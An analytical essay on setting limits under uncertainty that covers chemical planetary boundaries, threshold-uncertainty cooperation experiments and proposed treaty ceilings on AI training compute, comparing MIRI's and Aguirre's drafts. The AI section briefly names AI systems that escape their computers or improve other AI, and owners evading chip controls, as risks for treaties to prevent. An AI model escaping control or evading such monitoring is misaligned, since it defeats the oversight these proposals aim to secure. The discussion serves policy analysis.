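The scale has since grown, with more than 350,000 chemicals now registered for production and use, according to *Chemistry must respond to the crisis of transgression of planetary boundaries*. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* recalls that Linn Persson and colleagues criticized the category in 2013, arguing that the boundary probably covers many distinct threats. They thought a chemical would threaten the planet if it disrupted a vital Earth-system process in a way nobody had foreseen, if people discovered this only once the problem was or would inevitably become global, and if they could not easily reverse it. Because the disruption is unforeseen, scientists cannot set a limit for it in advance.

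### Production that outruns testing

In 2022 Persson and another group of colleagues compared how fast companies produce and release new substances with how fast authorities can assess them, instead of trying to find the harmful level. Chemical production had grown fiftyfold since 1950, and they expected it to triple again by 2050. They concluded that production and releases "exceed societies' ability to conduct safety related assessments and monitoring", and therefore that the safe operating space had been exceeded, though they did not say where its boundary was. *One planet*, a call for a global scientific panel on chemicals and waste, quotes their statement about assessments and monitoring with approval.

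Suppose companies introduce 2,000 substances a year and regulators can assess 500. The number of unassessed substances then grows by 1,500 a year. If a few in every thousand are dangerous, the number of undiscovered dangers grows too. Persson's argument relies only on the two rates and the premise that some substances are harmful, and both are much easier to establish than a threshold.

Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities”*, shared the concern of Persson's group but argued that they had found a societal boundary, the limit of what regulators can handle. He argued that they had not shown where the planetary boundary lies or that people had crossed it, though he thought people probably had. He compared the state of knowledge with that on carbon dioxide in 1956, when the physicist Gilbert Plass estimated that doubling its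 concentration would warm the planet by 3.6 °C.

He is right about what Persson's group measured. A regulator who doubled the number of inspectors would improve the measure without changing the chemicals in the sea. But the measure is still useful, because a safe limit can depend on how well we can detect danger. A driver in fog should go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, whether or not there is anything on the road.

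### A limit of zero

In 2023 Richardson and colleagues turned this argument into a boundary. The control variable is the share of synthetic chemicals released into the environment without adequate safety testing, and the limit is 0 percent. They reasoned that people had repeatedly been surprised by the effects of chemicals such as DDT and CFCs, so the only safe level for an unexamined substance is none. The boundary has no zone of increasing risk, and their table lists the current value only as "transgressed" because nobody knows the worldwide percentage. Their evidence came from the European Union's register, which covers a small part of the total. About 80 percent of the chemicals in it had been in use for at least ten years without a safety assessment.

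Governments can apply a limit of zero to new substances, as they already do for some products. For example, a company may not sell a medicine until a regulator has approved it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the seller, and if the regulator is slow, products are delayed rather than sold untested.

The limit is much harder to apply to substances already in use. If the European share held for all 350,000 registered chemicals, 280,000 would be awaiting assessment, and assessing them at 5,000 a year would take 56 years. To comply at once, governments would have to stop the release of most chemicals that industry uses, including many that are probably harmless. In practice they would need a timetable and an order of priority. A limit of zero provides neither, and it is exceeded whether 80 percent or 1 percent of chemicals are untested.

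The percentage of untested substances can also fall without progress. Suppose a country releases 100 substances, of which 80 are untested. If companies add another 100 that have passed their tests, the untested share falls from 80 to 40 percent, although the country now releases twice as many substances and the same 80 remain untested. The boundary's wording is also inconsistent. In their text, Richardson and colleagues require substances to be certified as harmless and monitored, but their table measures only whether they have been adequately tested. Under the table's definition, a company could release a chemical that it had tested thoroughly and found to be poisonous.

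Most of the difficulty then lies in deciding what counts as "adequate" safety testing. Richardson and colleagues admit that safety studies usually look at narrow kinds of toxicity and miss the effects of mixtures. The 350,000 substances form about 61 billion possible pairs, too many to test them all. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* adds that companies keep relevant data confidential, that some products have an unknown or variable composition, and that chemicals change into others in the environment.

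The framework covers only effects on the Earth system, which few safety studies consider. When the chemist Thomas Midgley presented a CFC in 1930, he inhaled it and blew out a candle to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable. It would have passed any safety test of the time, and no one discovered its effect on ozone for more than forty years. A limit of zero untested releases would therefore have allowed CFCs, the only group of synthetic substances known to have damaged a planetary process.

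Some researchers prefer to set limits for one family of chemicals at a time. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (2022) calls a single boundary for all novel entities "an insurmountable task", partly because so much data is missing. It proposes one for PFAS, a group of very long-lasting compounds found in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. The paper compares PFAS in rain with official drinking-water guidelines and finds that even rain in Antarctica and on the Tibetan Plateau exceeded the American advisory level for one of the compounds, PFOA. Like the revised nitrogen limit, the proposed PFAS boundary is based on a stated harm, but it also depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the guideline. The US Environmental Protection Agency had lowered its advisory level for PFOA to 0.004 nanograms per litre only in June 2022. The previous level was 70 for PFOA and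 a related compound combined, and rain in both places was far below it.

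## Experiments on groups that do not know where danger begins

A limit protects people only if they keep to it. A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so it has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Since 2008, researchers have studied this problem by asking small groups in a laboratory to prevent a shared loss with their own money. In later versions, the players didn't know how much money the group needed to prevent it.

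### A shared loss and a known target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the original game. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group has to collect €120 by the end. If it succeeds, the players keep whatever they have left. If it fails, they lose that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version. The fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so nobody gets a contribution back.

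Players who share the burden equally give €20 each and keep €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps on average €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Groups therefore clearly gain from reaching the target only when the risk is 90 percent. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the 90 percent version, reports that only about half of the groups reached the target even then.

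### Hiding the target

In Milinski's game the players knew the target but not whether the loss would strike. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, both economists, made the target uncertain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Ten groups of ten players played under each condition. Every player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. For every chip bought, each of the ten players received €0.05. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Players also held €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up in debt.

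The group played once. Beforehand, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

When everyone knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of the ten groups succeeded. In another condition, the computer drew the required number after the players had bought their chips, and every number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. Nine groups in this condition bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, did not undermine cooperation.

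Danger in this game comes from buying too few chips, so the safe end of the range is the top, 200. The groups would have done best to buy that many. If every player had bought all 20 chips, each would have ended with €10 for certain, before counting the €20. If every player had bought only the cheap chips, each would have ended with nothing, and if nobody had bought any, each would have lost €4. One person in charge of all ten accounts would have chosen the safe end, as the community around the lake did when the loss was large enough, but ten separate players did not.

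### Why a single chip stops mattering

Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135 between them. The tenth player should buy 15. If she buys 14, she saves €0.95 (the price of the chip minus her own €0.05 return) but loses €15 because the group falls one chip short. So she wants to buy her share as long as she expects the others to buy theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Everyone buying nothing is also an equilibrium, since one player can't reach 150 alone, so the group has to settle on the better of the two.

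When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of a loss by at most one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to a player. An expensive chip still costs her €0.95 after her return, so she does better to keep the money whatever the others do. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which every player is better off holding back even though they would all be better off if they all contributed.

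The outcome depends on the width of the range, w. If X is a player's loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b her return from it, she will buy the last chips as long as X/w is at least c − b. The widest range at which cooperation is still an equilibrium is therefore

w = X/(c − b) = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

In other words, each player must stand to lose at least as much as it would cost her to cover the whole range alone. Covering a range of 100 chips would cost her €95, but she has only €15 at stake. The group has €150 at stake, and covering the range would cost it only €50 after counting everyone's returns.

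Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line by adding three narrower ranges with the same midpoint. The first and last rows below show the 2012 results.

| Chips needed | Width | Average bought by a group | Result for ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | 0 | 150.9 | 8 safe | 98% |
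| 145–155 | 10 | 153.5 | 4 safe, 6 with a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 117.4 | none with any chance | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 112.9 | none with any chance | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 77.2 | 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range in which danger might begin widened from 10 to 20, as the formula predicts. With a range of 140 to 160, the best group bought only 139 chips. The formula predicts that players facing ranges this wide or wider will buy nothing. They still bought some chips, but mostly cheap ones.

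### Longer games

These players chose once, while governments negotiate for decades and can see what the others have done. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) used the ten-round game, with six players who had €40 each and could propose group targets in rounds 1 and 6. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money for certain. All ten groups that knew the threshold of €120 reached it. Other groups knew only that it lay between €0 and €240. Two in ten of these would have reached €120 when players knew the odds of each value, and one in ten or none when they didn't. In the last condition, a student in another room had set the odds by spreading 50 balls over a grid without knowing what they were for. Not even the experimenters knew the odds, which is closer to the position of scientists estimating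 when an ice sheet will tip.

Average proposals were close to €120 in every condition, but only one of the 40 groups facing an uncertain threshold collected what its members had proposed. Early contributions mattered a great deal. In the condition with unknown odds, a group that gave €6 in the first round ended with €26, while one that gave €14 ended with €118.

Dannenberg and colleagues describe a total contribution of €120 as an equilibrium even when the threshold is uncertain, because the possible thresholds were €20 apart. This holds only for very small deviations. If all the possible thresholds are equally likely, a player who gives €20 like everyone else expects to keep €11.70, and one who gives €18 expects slightly less. But a player who gives nothing while the other five still give €20 each expects €20.60, so the temptation to free-ride was strong in this game too.

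Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the ten-round game in Australia with 240 people. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. For some of the groups that knew only the range, the researchers unexpectedly narrowed it after round 5, as better science might do.

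| What players knew | Average collected | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109.40 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124.20 | 61% |

Uncertainty did much less damage here than in the game played once. The researchers calculated that self-interested players facing the widest range would give about $11 in total, but the actual groups gave nine times that. Groups given the narrow warning had a better chance of avoiding the loss, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference could be luck.

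Groups that received the narrow warning could have guaranteed their safety by giving $132 in total, or $22 each, which would have left each player with $18. Most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which gives each player an even chance of keeping $20 or $2, an average of $11. Only two of the ten groups reached $132. Part of the reason is that each player could gain about 50 cents on average by giving $2 less while everyone else gave $22. If all six do that, the total falls to $120.

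### Results that point the other way

Uncertainty doesn't always reduce cooperation. Dannenberg and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which uncertainty could raise contributions under some conditions. Michael McBride found this when the shared benefit was valuable, Ramzi Suleiman and colleagues found it when the average threshold was high, and Koji Kotani and colleagues found it when the uncertainty was moderate.

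The formula can explain the first of these, and probably the third. If the loss is large enough, each player wants to cover the whole range, whose top is higher than a known threshold in its middle. Groups facing a range of 145–155 did buy slightly more chips than groups that needed exactly 150, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. If each player had stood to lose €95 or more instead of €15, cooperation would have been an equilibrium even with the range of 100 to 200, and the target would have been 200 chips.

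Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold. This is a reason to expect weaker cooperation on processes such as species loss, where the harm is gradual and there may be no global threshold.

### What a published limit changes

A conservative limit gives everyone one number to aim at. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which models the same kind of game, says that groups lose a "focal point" for coordination when the threshold is uncertain. A published limit could replace that focal point. It could also survive attempts to confuse people about the science, which the paper treats as a second source of uncertainty that research does not reduce.

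But most of the groups in these experiments already had a target. When the threshold lay somewhere between 140 and 160 chips, 69 percent of players proposed 160, the safe end, but the groups bought 117. When the range was 100 to 200, the most common proposal was again the safe end, and only 18 percent of players bought as many chips as they had pledged.

The payoffs show why a published limit alone has so little effect. Suppose a panel of scientists publishes a limit for the 100–200 game and asks every player to buy 20 chips. Nine players comply, and the tenth must decide how many to buy.

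| Chips she buys | Group total | Chance of the loss | Her expected payoff | With a €9 fine for buying fewer than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0% | €10 | €10 |
| 10 (cheap ones only) | 190 | 10% | €18 | €9 |
| 0 | 180 | 20% | €17 | €8 |

Publishing the limit does not change the fourth column, because the €15 loss still depends on the unknown threshold. The player gains €8 by ignoring the limit. If all ten players do the same, they buy 100 chips, suffer the loss and end up with nothing.

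A fine of more than €8 leaves a player better off complying when the others do. A fine of more than €10 leaves her better off complying whatever they do, since €10 is the most she can save by buying nothing. Whoever imposes the fine only has to count her chips and doesn't need to know the threshold. The fine also requires a published limit, because otherwise nobody could tell who had broken it.

Where the range is narrow, a limit could help without a fine. Groups in the Australian experiment that received the narrow warning were aiming at the midpoint and would have gained from aiming $12 higher. A limit of $132, published by someone they trusted, might have persuaded them to do so. Some players would still have been tempted to give a little less, but the 50 cents they stood to gain is small compared with the €8 in the example.

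Barrett and Dannenberg applied the same reasoning to the carbon dioxide boundary. If the threshold for the ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million and the loss from crossing it is large enough, countries would do best collectively to stay at 350. Countries acting separately could be expected to pass 550 unless each one's own loss was large enough to justify staying at 350. Barrett (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Dangerous" Climate Change*, concluded that enforcement remains the central challenge.

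Reviewing what countries pledge is a weaker tool than fining them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a review process like the one in the Paris Agreement and found that it changed players' targets and pledges more than their contributions. Any increase in average contributions was relatively small. Fines have a better record in simpler games. In a 2000 experiment without a threshold, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce the earnings of group members who gave too little, and in groups that stayed together contributions rose towards the maximum. The payoff example suggests that fines should also work with a hidden threshold, but this is an inference, not an experimental result.

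Without an experimenter to collect fines, countries have to penalize each other, and they usually lose something by doing so. The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty by restricting trade with them in ozone-depleting substances. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest tariffs on countries that do too little about their emissions. Some draft AI agreements also include penalties.

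### From students to governments and companies

Most players were students, and the stakes were a few hours' wages at most. Dannenberg's 300 players earned €13.08 each on average. The experiments are good evidence that wide uncertainty about a threshold can break up cooperation among people who want to cooperate, since the effect appeared in two countries and in both short and long games, but they are poor evidence about how much uncertainty governments can tolerate. The dividing line of 15.8 chips comes from the prices in one game, and the study in Australia suggests only that the range of uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 percent either side of the threshold.

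A government would compare its own country's loss from a disaster with the cost of covering the whole uncertain range alone. For a large country that expected to lose almost everything, the loss might exceed the cost even if the range were very wide. This is less likely for a company, because it keeps the profit from going further and most of the damage would fall on other people. Barrett and Dannenberg wrote that applying their conditions to the real world would need further research.

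The players also had the same money, faced the same loss and did not know one another's identities. Countries differ in wealth and exposure, and they disagree about what a fair share is. These differences probably make cooperation harder, since players in Dannenberg's experiment often gave less when they saw others giving little. But countries can trade, form alliances and retaliate over many years, which none of these players could do.

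The games also assume that contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. Emissions work that way, but AI training runs might not. If one run above a certain size could cause a disaster, restraint by other companies would not make up for it. A company that could start such a run would have a strong reason to hold back if the disaster would ruin it too and no rival was close behind. If it expected a rival to start one anyway, holding back would make it only slightly safer.

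## Proposed ceilings on AI training compute

In the laboratory games, an organiser could fine players by counting their chips, without knowing how many the group needed. Governments worried about advanced AI could also count the computation used to train a model. A company trains a large AI model by passing huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised computer chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute ceiling forbids using more than a stated amount in a training run.

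The total is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second when it runs at half its top speed, which is realistic for training. That gives these training times:

| Training compute | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 week | 3 hours | under 2 minutes |
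| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 years | 32 years | 4 months |

Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so only a few private individuals could train at even the smallest of these scales without renting computers. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs a data centre that is very hard to hide.

### Why count operations

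Ideally, a government would limit what AI models can do rather than the computing used to train them. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, give this reason for limiting training compute in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

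MIRI adds some practical advantages, adapted from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the total compute before starting, which makes it hard to cross a limit by accident, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. Compute also rises with cost, so a limit on large runs does not affect small developers. MIRI concedes that compute is only loosely linked to danger, because better data and methods can produce a more capable model with less compute.

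Compute already appears in law, but as a notification threshold. A company that exceeds it takes on extra duties but may still train its model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Developers of general-purpose models above that level, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk", must notify the European Commission and assess the dangers. An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set reporting duties at 10^26 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses this use of compute to identify models that deserve a regulator's attention.

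A compute threshold that works for notification may be a poor ceiling. If a notification threshold is too low, companies file some unnecessary forms, and officials can raise it the next year. Setting a ceiling or an environmental limit too low or too high can do much more harm.

### The first drafts

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted one of the first treaties whose main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. They wrote it because many experts and politicians had called for international rules on AI, but few had tried to draft any. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals that followed, reports suggested thresholds of 10^24 FLOP from Trager and colleagues and 10^25 FLOP from the campaign group PauseAI. It also records a disagreement about whether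 thresholds should count only the initial training or also the compute used to improve and run the finished model.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, that can break out of the computers they run on, or that work without known bounds on what they can do. It would also keep AI's general abilities below a superhuman level. A limit on compute could serve the last of these aims but does little for the other three, since a small model might also help to improve others. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, noted that the plan would put all development of the most advanced AI under a single international body. He endorsed it but thought it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

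### A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

The most detailed draft comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary. The United States and China would lead it, and as many other countries as possible would join. The treaty has to be international because restraint by one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

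The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of a finished model ("post-training") above 10^23 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over the code and data for inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They would allow only training methods on an approved list, because the treaty also restricts research into more efficient methods. Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission. To enforce these limits, countries would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Someone with 16 hidden H100s could reach the reporting level in a week but would need two years to reach the ceiling.

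These figures are not based on an estimate of where danger starts. MIRI's researchers write that "nobody knows" how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. They considered the main forecasting tool, scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as its training compute grows. Developers can use small experiments to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text, but nobody can reliably infer from that whether the model could design a weapon or run a laboratory. The laws also hold only while the data and training methods stay the same.

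Scher and colleagues give one probability, reporting that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that future AI will cause human extinction. They call a risk of that size unacceptable. This supports having a treaty, but it doesn't help anyone choose between ceilings of 10^24 and 10^26, because it doesn't show how the risk changes with the amount of compute.

MIRI's researchers know that many existing models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and they judge that none of these was dangerous enough in 2025 to threaten a catastrophe. They put the ceiling below those models as a precaution. They compare the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. They also call the choice a gamble. If the world adopted their numbers, it would be betting that nobody could train a superintelligence either with 10^24 FLOP and the methods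 available when the treaty began, or with 10^22 FLOP and methods developed illegally afterwards.

The safety margin has no stated size, but a rough check is possible. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. MIRI expected a treaty to need one to two years to come into force, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, by the time the treaty took effect, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a 2025 run of between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the ceiling could then match DeepSeek-V3, though the largest models of 2025 would still be well above the ceiling.

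A higher ceiling would make violations easier to detect, because inspectors can find a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips more easily than one of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight. The ceiling also depends on the treaty's purpose. Someone worried about job losses might want to stop any model from surpassing those that already exist, while MIRI wants only to prevent an unacceptably dangerous one. MIRI still recommends a ceiling below the existing models because it doesn't know how far above them the danger begins.

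### Changing the number and punishing those who exceed it

A technical body set up by the treaty would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether the limits still made sense. If waiting would endanger security, the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first the council would have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A review conference would meet every three years.

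Scher and colleagues defend the veto as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it can block tighter rules just as easily. Suppose the tests showed that new methods had made 10^24 FLOP dangerous, and the director cut the ceiling to 10^23. Either country could restore the old ceiling a month later by refusing to agree. This is a serious weakness in a limit that is likely to need lowering over time. A rule that kept a tighter limit in place until both countries voted to loosen it would remove much of the problem.

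The penalties begin with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. If these fail, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Countries should use them only as a last resort, keep them in proportion to the threat, and publish the conditions under which they will stop. A country may leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips, and others could still act against it if it tried to build a superintelligence.

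Under the draft's definitions, a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation counts as trying to create superintelligence. This would include a company that spent about a million dollars on an unauthorised run slightly above 10^24 FLOP, although Scher and colleagues think that models many times larger were not yet dangerous. The ceiling would become a bright line of the kind Margolis and Nævdal described for environmental standards. The advantage is that officials could punish a violation without having to prove the model was dangerous.

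The rules would be hardest to apply to the two leading countries, China and the United States. The council acts only by consensus, so under the draft's wording it could not find that either had broken the treaty unless that country agreed. However, any country with credible evidence may take Protective Actions on its own, so these two countries' compliance would depend on each one's fear of what the other might do.

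### A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP

Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher. The chapter "How to not build AGI" in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 operations per second on running a model, the latter equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips working on one system. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP of training or 10^18 operations per second of use.

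He explains in a footnote that he chose the training limit because it was more compute than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. He adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified once people better understand how ability grows with compute. He and MIRI both set their ceilings relative to the size of existing models, his above and MIRI's below. He names no safety margin and no level at which he expects danger to begin.

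The two ceilings differ partly because they serve different purposes. Aguirre wants his to stop runaway development towards superintelligence. He calls compute a blunt tool and thinks that a cap, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to stop AI that matches people at most tasks, which could itself do great harm. He relies on the law to address that risk. Companies that build systems combining high ability, broad scope and the freedom to act by themselves would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A company could escape the strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties, or that it used at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

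Nobody could train or offer a model above the cap until countries had agreed to raise it. Aguirre would have chips enforce much of this. A chip would need regular permission from an outside authority to keep computing, and the authority could stop a run by withholding permission. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips. He would start by having the United States ask companies to stop runs above 10^27 FLOP, a pause the United States could lift if other countries refused to follow. A new international agency would later agree the cap with member countries. It could lower the cap to account for better training methods, or raise it if developers could prove that their models were safe.

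MIRI and Aguirre disagree about whether current chips are ready for these controls. Aguirre writes that existing chips have the hardware for a first version. At MIRI, Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways around controls on current chips, and cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could withstand a capable government. Until such chips exist, they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off. Aguirre's high limit makes his view easier to defend, since only a few companies own enough chips to approach it. MIRI's limit requires tracking clusters a few thousand times smaller.

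### What counts towards the total

A ceiling also needs a rule for which compute counts. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre adds the compute used to improve a model to the compute used to train it. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and improved with another 2 × 10^26 therefore totals 1.1 × 10^27, which is over his limit. He also counts the compute behind any model that helped train it. If a company uses a model of 10^27 FLOP to produce training material for a small one, a method called distillation, the small model inherits the full total and is over the limit too. He does not count discarded trial models.

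MIRI's draft counts each run separately. The total covers the computation used to adjust a model's weights, so the compute behind an older model that generated the training data does not appear to count. A developer could also split further training into several runs, each below 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could stop either tactic, because they must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and every method it uses. However, they would have to use judgement, whereas applying Aguirre's rule only involves adding up compute.

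The draft puts no limit on running models. Its monitors would check that chips are running existing models and not training new ones. Training currently looks different because it moves far more data between chips. Scher and colleagues say this would be enough because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being used. They write that if someone trained a model that could, governments would have to control use as well as training, with more intrusive methods.

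| | Scher and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Further training | at most 10^23 FLOP a run | counts towards the ceiling |
| Running a model | monitored, no cap | 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Reporting starts at | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Estimate of where danger starts | none | none |
| Position when proposed | below the leading models | above all models |
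| Existing models over the ceiling | stay in use | none when proposed |

### Models already over the line

By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Besides DeepSeek-V3, they include DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download, at about 5 × 10^24. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute of models whose developers do not publish it. It put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, or about 500 times MIRI's ceiling.

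Like the carbon dioxide boundary, MIRI's ceiling would therefore be exceeded from the start, but it would not require a return below the limit. People could keep using the old models and train them further by up to 10^23 FLOP a run, which for gpt-oss-120B is 2 percent of the original compute. Scher and colleagues allow this because no government could recall every copy of the many models already published, but a government could stop the large runs needed to change them substantially.

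They cite arms control as a precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ones. An AI treaty that left every existing model in service would be much less strict. It would be safe only if none of those models were dangerous, which MIRI judged to be true of the models of 2025. Larger models trained before the treaty began would also be exempt, so companies would have a reason to finish big runs early. A treaty could discourage this by exempting only models trained before negotiations started.

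Aguirre's rules are stricter on this point, because they ban using any model over the cap as well as training it. When he wrote, no model had reached 10^27 FLOP, so the ban would not have affected any existing model. But a training run twice the size of Grok 4's would reach that level, and companies now publish few compute figures, so one may well have passed the cap since. If so, governments that adopted the proposal as written would have to withdraw a model already in use or raise the cap.

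### What experts thought of compute thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about how to set limits for AI, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Of 379 people invited from universities, governments, companies and civil society, 166 took part in September and October 2024.

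| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| If a compute threshold is passed, the company should assess the risks further | 0.97 |
| ... it should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
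| There should be at least two levels of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute. Private-sector participants were slightly against using compute to decide which systems need scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were for it (0.79). The gap could reflect companies' interest in avoiding the cost of scrutiny, or the fact that some of them know best how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

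Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect guide to risk, and 26 wanted compute thresholds used only alongside other kinds. Three thought compute thresholds were sufficient by themselves, and four strongly opposed them.

These results support notification thresholds much more than ceilings. A ceiling bans a training run because of its compute alone, which is close to what the experts rejected most clearly. They were far more willing to stop development over a model's abilities, and agreed (1.27) that a company should pause if its model has abilities that no safeguards could make acceptable. MIRI objects that such a rule takes effect only once the dangerous model exists. The experts gave that problem little weight in 2024. They strongly agreed (1.46) with checking models against thresholds before release, but were close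 to neutral (0.46) about checking before training, the only stage at which a ceiling can work.

The survey is weaker evidence about an international treaty than about domestic regulation. None of its statements proposed a worldwide ban on training above a certain size, and the participants were thinking mainly about what a company should do when it passes a threshold. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it included no question about whether they are appropriate at all.

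The experts had firmer views about who should choose the numbers. They opposed leaving the choice to companies alone (−1.43) or governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08). They were also worried about conflicts of interest (1.54, the second-highest score in the survey). MIRI's draft gives the final say to two governments whose companies lead the field.

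## Placing a compute ceiling by the planetary boundaries rule

MIRI and Aguirre proposed ceilings of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP without estimating where danger begins. Rockström and colleagues didn't know where most of their dangers began either, but they chose a control variable, estimated the zone in which the danger point probably lies, set the limit at the safe end of that zone, and expected to revise it as evidence came in. A regulator can try the same steps on AI training.

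### Compute as a control variable

The planetary boundaries researchers looked for quantities that apply to every sub-system, have good data and track change reliably. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, since every model has a figure that its developer can work out. It does much worse than carbon dioxide on the third. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, and physicists can calculate how much heat a given concentration traps, but nobody can calculate how much danger a given number of FLOP creates.

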